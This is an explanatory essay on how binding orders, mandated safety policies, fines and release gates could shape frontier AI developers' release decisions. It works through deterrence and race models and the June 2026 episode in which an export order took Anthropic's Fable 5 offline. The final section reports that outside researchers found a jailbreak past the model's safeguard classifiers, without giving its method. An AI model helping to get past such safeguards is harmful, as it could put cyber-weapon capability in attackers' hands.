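# Binding orders, safety-culture requirements and the release decisions of frontier AI developers

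## What counts as a binding requirement on an AI developer?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field in the United States. Governments can demand documents from such companies, require them to write and follow a safety policy, fine them, make a release wait for permission, or order a model off the market. All of these are binding in the sense that a public authority can punish a company for refusing. They may not change how a company weighs the danger of a release against revenue and competition, since a company can sometimes obey a rule with almost no expense or effort.

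### The release decision

A developer trains a new model, then lets its own staff use it for everyday work and research, then makes a limited release to chosen customers, and finally makes a general release. Deployment means putting the model to use, inside or outside the company. The release decision is the developer's choice of whether to deploy the model, when, to whom and with which safeguards. Training is part of the sequence because a company can stop there too. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

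The company's own leaders decide at each step, unless a law or an order removes that choice. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. Anthropic explains its reasons for going ahead in risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on an argument about marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what is already in the world. The Trust is a body that elects part of the board.

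Developers weigh revenue, rivals' timing, expected harm and reputation when deciding whether to release a model. A limited release reduces revenue because some customers cannot yet buy the model. Some written policies address rivals' timing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed its framework that year so that it would consider releasing a model of "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

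Expected harm is harder to assess, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) shows how much judgement this takes. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach its "critical" threshold for cyber capability. It added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. A harmful release can damage a company's reputation, and so can refusing to cooperate with a government that has asked for caution.

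### From a request for information to an order to stop

Public authorities can use at least eight instruments to affect this decision. The table lists them from lightest to heaviest, but the order is approximate because a rich company may fear a thorough audit more than a small fine.

| Instrument | What the company must do | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Hand over documents or answers by a deadline | The authority chooses the questions; the company has no safety level to meet |
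| Mandated safety policy | Write, publish or follow a safety plan | The law lists the topics; the company fills in much of the content |
| Inspection or audit | Open its models, records or staff to an examiner | The law, or the company's own policy if that is what the examiner checks |
| Fine | Pay for a breach | Whoever wrote the rule that the company broke |
| Licence condition | Keep meeting a requirement in order to go on operating | The regulator |
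| Approval gate | Hold the product back until the regulator agrees | The regulator |
| Growth cap | Stay below a given size or output until it has corrected stated faults | The regulator, in an order to one company |
| Order to stop | Withdraw the product or withhold it | The authority, often case by case |

A request for information is usually the first step of an investigation. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can send one to any provider of a general-purpose model. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the Commission's *Article 91* page. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to compel an answer on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the office could engage with providers informally before then.

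*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) contains the best-known legal requirement for an AI safety policy. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it defines thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both when it decides to deploy a model (which the statute defines as releasing it to third parties) or to use one extensively inside the company. Each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, provided it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The law imposes no waiting period before release, because a company may publish its report on a new model at the same time as the model itself.

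Under California's law, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable to a penalty. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends the arrangement as an answer to an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave society exposed. California therefore trusts companies to design their own practices and gives public bodies powers to verify what they claim.

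Inspection lets outsiders check a developer without relying on the company's own account. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, demand access to it, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. Tam reports in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's, provide closer scrutiny.

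The lighter instruments rely on fines for enforcement. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers and a smaller share for larger ones, although repeated violations could add up.

The stricter kinds of requirement are more familiar from older industries. A nuclear operator can lose the right to run its reactor if it stops meeting its licence conditions. In the United States, drug makers may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Before giving approval, regulators in some industries ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Federal Reserve imposed a growth cap on the bank Wells Fargo, barring it from expanding its assets until it had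 repaired its internal controls. For AI, the nearest thing to an order to stop in the United States came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export of its Mythos and Fable models, even to foreign nationals on its own staff (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The licence requirement in effect took the models away from the public.

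A binding order is a command from a public authority to a named company, backed by legal penalties. The California law, by contrast, applies to every company above its thresholds and lets each one choose its release date.

### Promises made under threat

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can directly enforce, but it can still have legal consequences. California forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may therefore break the law even if no rule requires the safeguard. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys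 general.

Some promises fall between binding and voluntary because the company making them expects an order if it refuses. For example, on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release to other partners. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, the order expressly created no mandatory licence, though refusing might damage a developer's reputation and bring national security scrutiny. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not have required a permit without a statute authorising it. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used an existing power, export control, against Anthropic.

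OpenAI was then preparing GPT-5.6, and two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a release. OpenAI complied on 26 June. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also objected that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default".

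Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reads these events as coercion, arguing that after the action against Anthropic, every later request carried an implicit threat. The sequence of events makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for a month, including at meetings in early June, so its cooperation began before the Commerce Department acted. OpenAI had not anticipated restrictions as severe as government approval of each customer and a launch with only about 20 partners. The threat may therefore better explain why OpenAI accepted those terms than why it was willing to talk.

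Adam Conner's analysis for the think tank is also an argument for action by Congress. He makes a similar case in Lawfare, so the two articles represent one person's view. Conner (2026) observes in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October the administration had not published the framework that followed from the executive order. Outsiders could not check what developers had agreed to, or what would happen if they declined. The White House Accord that several AI companies signed in September is also voluntary.

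In a borderline case, the label matters less than whether an authority has a legal power it could use against the company and whether the company has reason to think the authority would use it. If both are true, a request can work much like a binding order, except that the company has no formal decision to challenge in court.

### Safety culture and safety management systems

Some proposals address a developer's habits, usually called its safety culture, rather than individual releases. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in 1986 in INSAG-1, its report on the Chernobyl accident, and expanded on it in INSAG-3 two years later. People in the nuclear industry began using the term before its meaning was settled, and the group tried to define it in INSAG-4, published as the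 IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991).

It defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" by which safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants. Under this definition, managers supply a framework of responsibilities, training, resources and rewards, and staff respond to it with a questioning attitude, care and open communication. To make safety an "overriding" priority in practice, a plant operator's policy should make plain that safety comes before production and project schedules if they conflict, and bonuses should not depend on output alone.

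A safety management system, as distinct from a safety culture, is a documented routine for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. IAEA advisers treated such systems as one thing managers must check, and they warned that good practices are not sufficient if people apply them mechanically. At an AI developer, the system would include the list of dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the form that someone signs before launch. The culture shows in how people decide whether to delay a launch when a bad test result arrives two days before it.

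An inspector can easily read the documents of a safety management system, but can judge attitudes only from indirect evidence. The advisory group proposed looking for such evidence, for example by asking whether staff follow procedures even when quicker methods are available. It also expected organisations under examination to reply, "But this is what we do already". Seven years later, the foreword to a follow-up guide, IAEA (1998), acknowledged that nobody had yet adequately summarised how to apply the principle in practice.

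### Four possible effects and a missing comparison

A developer could respond to a binding requirement in four ways. It might release a model later, or to fewer people at first. It might keep its release date but add stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. These cost money, and for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on a standard AI chip, on automated attempts to break its own protections. A developer might also change its internal process, so that someone new must sign off or someone who used to advise can now refuse. Or it might only produce a document describing what it would have done anyway.

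Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a legal requirement has changed a developer's process or only its paperwork. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has sections on when the company accepts a risk and who is responsible for managing it, both of which a real change of process would affect. But in announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and already included practices beyond what the law requires. If so, the legal duty produced a public description of an existing system. That description may still be useful to a regulator, who now has a text to enforce, but it would not show that the duty changed any release decision.

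It is hard to tell whether a rule changed a company's conduct, because nobody observes what the company would have done without it. California's legislature found in its own statute that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and it gave inconsistent and insufficient reporting as the reason to make the duty mandatory. A researcher who counts published frameworks after the law took effect will therefore find plenty, but most of the large companies would have had one anyway. Comparing conduct before and after a rule does not remove the problem, because in the meantime models grow more capable, rivals release theirs, and accidents alarm the whole industry. Comparing states with different laws does not help much either if a company writes one policy and sells the same model everywhere.

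Occasionally a company states its plan before an authority intervenes, or reveals it afterwards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-5.6 was launching in limited preview at the government's request "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The Center for American Progress article that quotes him also cites a report of 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, that the administration had cleared a broad launch. This is about the closest the evidence comes to a measured delay, but the cause is unclear because OpenAI's own announcement attributes the phased release to the government's request in one passage and to the company's uncertainty about misuse in another.

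## Why would a binding rule change a release decision?

Since nobody can observe what a developer would have done without a rule, it helps to work out what the rule would have to change. Suppose a company has a finished AI model with a known weakness that would take eight weeks to fix. If it cares only about money and does not mind risk, it will release the model now rather than after the fix if

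G > s·q·H + p·F

G is the gain from not waiting, including eight weeks of revenue and the customers who would otherwise go to a rival. Releasing early raises the chance of serious harm by q. H is the size of that harm to everyone, and s is the share of it that the developer bears, for example through lawsuits and lost business. The legal terms are p, the chance that an authority penalises the early release, and F, the size of the penalty.

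### A worked example

The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real release. The fine is 3 per cent of an assumed annual turnover of $65 billion. That rate is the percentage ceiling that the EU's AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| G, gain from not waiting | $400 million |
| q, added chance of serious harm | 5 per cent |
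| H, size of the harm | $20 billion |
| s, share the developer bears | 0.1 |
| F, fine | $1.95 billion |
| p, chance of the fine | 10 per cent |

The expected harm is 5 per cent of $20 billion, or $1 billion. The developer bears a tenth of that, $100 million, and its expected fine is $195 million. Its total expected cost is therefore $295 million, which is less than the $400 million it would gain, so it releases the model. The expected harm to society as a whole is larger than the developer's gain, and some of that gain is only business taken from rivals.

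If nothing else changed, the chance of a fine would have to exceed about 15 per cent before the developer waited. A rule that also binds its rivals can have a larger effect. If they must fix similar weaknesses before release, impatient customers cannot switch to a rival that releases sooner, and G might fall to $150 million. The developer would then wait, because $295 million is more than $150 million. Even a 3 per cent chance of the fine would be enough. Some penalty is still necessary, because the developer's own share of the harm is only $100 million, which is less than G.

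California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small to change the developer's decision in this example. Even if the state were certain to collect it, the fine would raise the developer's cost only from $100 million to $101 million, and the developer would release the model with or without competition.

### How likely and how large a penalty must be

The penalty term comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources elsewhere. Offenders may have ordinary motives but face different costs and benefits. The theory covers tax evasion and traffic violations as well as theft and murder, so it extends easily to a company that breaks a safety rule.

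An offender who is indifferent to risk responds only to the penalty's probability multiplied by its size. A 10 per cent chance of a $1.95 billion fine deters such an offender as much as a 20 per cent chance of a fine half that size. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to the size of the penalty, and those who like risk respond more to its probability. Judges have often held that certainty of conviction deters better than severity, and Becker showed that this would imply that offenders like risk. A developer could act as if it liked risk even if its executives were cautious, because a company running out of money has a lot to gain from a successful launch and little left to lose from a fine.

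Catching offenders costs the state money, but raising a fine costs it very little. Becker found that if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few severely. AI regulators cannot follow this policy far, because statutes cap the fines. Becker also noted that severe penalties may be self-defeating if they make judges or juries unwilling to convict.

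The chance of a penalty is therefore the part that a regulator can most easily influence. An authority must notice the early release, prove that it broke a rule and decide to act. If it has a 50 per cent chance of noticing, a 50 per cent chance of then proving the breach and a 40 per cent chance of then imposing the fine, p is 10 per cent. Inspectors who can open a company's test records raise the chances of noticing and proving a breach, so a power of inspection may matter more than a higher maximum fine.

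Stopping this release takes a smaller expected fine than making the developer account for the full harm. Others bear $900 million of the expected $1 billion in harm, and p would have to be about 46 per cent for the expected fine to equal that amount.

### Why liability may not be enough

If courts always made developers compensate their victims in full, s would equal 1. The developer in the example would then face an expected cost of $1 billion from lawsuits and would wait without any regulator telling it to.

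Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide whether lawsuits or direct regulation control a risk better: whether private parties or regulators know more about the danger, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

A developer usually understands its own model better than an official does, which is a reason to prefer liability for AI. Developers' limited ability to pay and the low chance of a lawsuit are reasons to prefer regulation. A large developer might survive a bill for $20 billion, but a smaller one would go bankrupt, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. If they have one chance in five of winning a case and the developer can pay half the damages,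 s is only 0.1. It is less clear which approach costs less to administer. A regulator has to examine many releases that would have caused no harm, while courts act only after harm occurs, but a lawsuit over an AI accident could be long and expensive.

Regulation has its own weakness, because officials may demand too much or too little. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right reduction in risk, and that using both is generally better. In the worked example, suppose liability improves so that the developer bears a quarter of the harm, or $250 million. That alone does not outweigh the $400 million gain, and neither does the original combination of a one-tenth share and a possible fine. But the larger share and the possible fine together bring the expected cost to $445 million, so the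 developer waits.

### What rivals do to caution

A developer's gain from not waiting depends partly on what its competitors do, and their choices depend on its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it does not, the result is a disaster for everyone. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing. A team is indifferent to who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

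Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The value of winning rather than losing is the safety level multiplied by *e*. But the team also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when safety equals μ/(*e*·*n*), capped at 1. Every team choosing this safety level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

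With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues' two-team case gives a clear argument for a rule that binds everyone. They did not analyse a regulator, although they suggested that teams might agree to leave the equilibrium. Each team wins half the time whether both are careless or both are careful. Under full enmity, a law requiring complete safety from both would double each team's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5, because a win would no longer end in disaster half the time. Neither team would choose complete safety on its own, so both have a reason to welcome the law.

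The same equations apply to a law that binds only one of the two teams. The other team would choose a safety level of about 0.82 and win two-thirds of the races, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to about 12 per cent. In this case a one-sided rule still makes the race much safer, but it puts the company it binds at a disadvantage. This may be why developers object to rules that do not bind their competitors, even when those rules would reduce the danger.

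Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. If each team learns its own capability, or if everyone's capability becomes public, the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from one half to two-thirds. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a more mixed result for races between states, because competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races were usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improved the chance of victory.

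These results are a warning about laws that force developers to reveal how capable their unreleased AI systems are. They do not show that publishing safety policies is harmful, since both models concern information about capabilities. The race in *Racing to the Precipice* has one winner and happens only once, whereas AI developers share a market and release new systems every few months. A company that loses a month's sales can usually try again, which makes ordinary commercial rivalry milder than full enmity. The model fits better if the company's leaders believe that the first developer to build a much more powerful system will keep its lead.

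### Why an order to stop differs from a fine

A company can decide that a fine is worth paying. An order to stop removes that choice, provided the company obeys. Becker made a similar point about prison, which prevents some offences because people cannot commit them while locked up.

An order still depends on penalties for defiance, but these are easier to apply than a fine for a poor safety decision, because the authority only has to show that the model is still on sale, not that the company tested it carelessly. Anyone can check whether a model is on sale, so the chance of a penalty is close to 1. This advantage is smaller for internal use, because outsiders cannot easily see whether a company's researchers are still using a model.

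The timing of an order also matters, because an order before launch prevents both the gain and the harm. Suppose instead that the $400 million would arrive evenly over the eight weeks and the authority withdraws the model after two. The developer keeps $100 million. If the risk is also spread evenly, its share of the expected harm falls to $25 million. Without a fine, it would still release the model even if it knew the order was coming, unless withdrawal itself was costly. With the expected fine of $195 million, it would wait. A late order may therefore limit harm without deterring release. It also cannot undo an earlier attack or recall a model whose files the public has downloaded.

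A regulator may hesitate to stop a product because the step is so drastic. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) discusses agencies whose only effective power was to suspend or withdraw a licence, for example by taking a television station off the air. Using that power was politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences, so companies had little reason to take the threat seriously.

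Their solution was an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator begins with persuasion and, if the company keeps refusing, moves in turn to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension and finally permanent loss of the licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator relents. Most cases should end at persuasion because both sides know that harsher sanctions would follow. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite called regulators with large powers that they seldom need to use "Benign Big Guns".

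In the inequality, escalation raises both p and F with each refusal. A company that expects only a fixed fine may delay compliance while it negotiates, since it earns money every week it delays. If resistance brings more inspections and larger penalties, delay is no longer attractive. Escalation suits AI developers in one respect, because they deal with the same authorities at each release. It is less suitable for a danger that could do its worst damage the first time, before the regulator has gone further than a warning letter.

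The evidence that enforcement pyramids work is weaker than the reasoning behind them. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. It identified a group that had enormous powers, including the power to shut businesses down, but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether those agencies achieved better results than the others. A power might be rarely used because companies fear it, or because the regulator is too timid to use it.

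### Leaders who care about harm

The inequality leaves out people who want to avoid harm for its own sake. Their concern has the same effect as a larger s. If the leaders in the worked example gave harm to others enough weight to raise s from 0.1 to 0.21, the existing 10 per cent chance of a fine would be just enough to make them wait. If s were above 0.4, they would wait even without the threat of a fine.

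Braithwaite's fieldwork suggests that such motives can be strong in business. He saw nursing home managers agree to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. When he asked why, some answered that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who drew on his experience of American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably comply if the threat to the dishonest few was credible. This was one official's judgement about another kind of rule, so we can't draw precise figures for AI companies from it. But it does suggest that penalties can reassure willing companies that others will not get away with cheating, an effect the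 inequality leaves out.

Harsh enforcement can damage this goodwill. People who believe they are acting responsibly may resent an inspector who treats them as criminals, and begin to look for loopholes. A regulator that assumes every developer responds only to money could therefore reduce s while trying to increase p.

A company's staff may also disagree among themselves. Braithwaite watched safety directors at coal mines take inspectors aside to show them hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. The directors expected head office to pay if an inspector insisted. A binding rule could help an AI developer's safety team in the same way, even if the expected fine were too small to influence the chief executive directly.

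Concern about harm can also favour early release. Leaders who think a rival would use powerful AI badly may see releasing first as the responsible choice. In the race model, such leaders have high enmity, and they cut precautions because they care who wins. A penalty on their own company does not address their fear of the rival, but a rule that also restrains the rival might.

### When nobody knows the risk

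The worked example assumed that the developer knew q to be 5 per cent. In practice, its estimate could be anywhere from below 1 to above 20 per cent. With the other values unchanged, the developer should release the model if q is below about 10 per cent and wait if it is higher, so estimates within this range could support either decision. Commercial pressure will tend to favour the lower estimates. If several developers have similar models and judge the danger separately, the most optimistic one is likely to release first.

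A regulator may be no better informed than the developer. This weakens the case for fining companies that misjudge a risk and strengthens the case for requiring them to investigate it. If companies must run specified tests before launch, the regulator can check compliance without knowing q. Requiring approval before release goes further by making uncertainty a reason to wait, whereas a developer free to decide for itself can treat the same uncertainty as permission to release. The drawback is that the regulator will sometimes delay a safe model.

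### Compliance on paper

The expected fine affects the release decision only if releasing early itself creates the risk of a fine. Suppose the law requires a written safety review, and a company can produce one for $5 million without fixing the weakness. Releasing now then costs the company $105 million, which is its $100 million share of the expected harm plus the cost of the review. It gains $400 million by doing so, so it writes the review and launches on the original date. Raising the fine to $10 billion would make the company more likely to write the review but would not delay the release.

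Ayres and Braithwaite describe how more detailed rules can lead to a cycle in which companies exploit gaps and officials write further rules to close them. A rule's effect on the release decision depends on whether an inspector can examine the tests and safeguards directly, and whether an inadequate result has a consequence.

### Safer models and bolder releases

A rule may also make a technology safer and still increase the total danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses a race between two states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. Making the most powerful version safer reduces the chance of disaster each time a state uses it, but also encourages states to use it when they would otherwise have chosen a weaker version or waited. This second effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the first.

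An AI developer could face a similar choice. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a limited version of its model would earn $300 million with a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of harm, and a full version would earn $700 million with a 30 per cent chance of the same harm. If the developer bears a tenth of the damage and faces no fine, the limited version is worth $280 million to it and the full version $100 million, so it releases the limited one. Better safeguards then halve the full version's risk to 15 per cent, which raises its value to the developer to $400 million, and the developer switches to it. The switch raises expected harm to society from $200 million to $3 billion, even though the full version is safer than before.

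Safeguards can reduce the overall danger despite risk compensation. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, further improvements do so once the technology is safe enough, and in the example the full version would do less expected harm than the limited one if its risk fell below 1 per cent. The model concerns rival states seeking a decisive strategic advantage, so it does not show how often companies behave this way. But it does give a reason to prefer a rule that limits the risk remaining after safeguards over one that merely requires a particular safeguard. A developer that must install a better filter can respond by releasing a more dangerous model behind it, unless the law also caps the remaining risk and the regulator can measure that risk.

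## What happened when governments ordered AI models withdrawn?

In June 2026 Anthropic faced a choice much like the one in the worked example. Researchers at another company had found a way around some of the safeguards on Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released. US officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or take the model down, and Anthropic kept it on sale. A few hours later the officials issued their demand as a legal order, and by that night nobody could use the model.

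### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for everyone, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin of safety. It also warned at launch that probably no model can fully resist jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards.

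Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also describes a dispute over Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive an earlier Mythos model. After officials had approved the list, Anthropic told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. However, a source close to the company claimed in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government several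 times about the planned release and met no objection.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the jailbreak within days of the release, and Amazon told Anthropic. Then on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

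Accounts of 12 June differ, though both could be true. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to remove both models because of a national security threat, with no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

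The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to the models, but it did not order a shutdown. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because Anthropic would also have needed a licence to give access to a French engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa, or to many of its own staff. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many businesses had built Anthropic's models into their own software, so a foreign employee could reach Fable 5 without logging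 in to it.

Peter Swire, a privacy law scholar, told Scientific American that the administration's real goal was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. The demand on the 1 p.m. call, if Anthropic's source described it accurately, was to take the models down altogether, which supports his view.

### A private letter to one company

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security confidentially tells a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.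 The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that such a letter does not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does. He said no interagency review took place in this case (S&P Global, 2026). The public would not normally have seen the text, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. Its story, reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), describes a threat of criminal and civil penalties. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not set out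 the evidence for that risk or explain why the order also covered citizens of allied countries.

It is doubtful that existing export controls cover remote use of Fable 5. Users send questions over the internet and get answers back, but they never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of technology, because the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and wrote in 2016 that merely potential access does not count. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions to similar effect. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law covered it.

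The government also had arguments for the controls. Access may give away some of the technology, because a foreign company can train its own model on a large number of another model's answers. An answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might also be controlled information itself. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that it could justify a ban on all foreign access. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had little time to consider the question.

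Anthropic obeyed the order even though it had better legal arguments than most companies that receive one. Disobeying would have exposed it to criminal penalties a few weeks after it filed to go public, at a valuation of $965 billion. An order with a weak legal basis can therefore be as effective as a sound one until a court rules.

### How serious was the weakness?

The government never published its technical case. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety by refusing to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to ...", as quoted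 in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Kessler attributed the order to the government's own assessment of the risk and denied that it rested on a phone call. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, was responsible for such assessments.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the flaws the model had found as minor and already known. The company later reported that less capable models could find the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic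 accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to a process with no stated facts or standards. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing anything.

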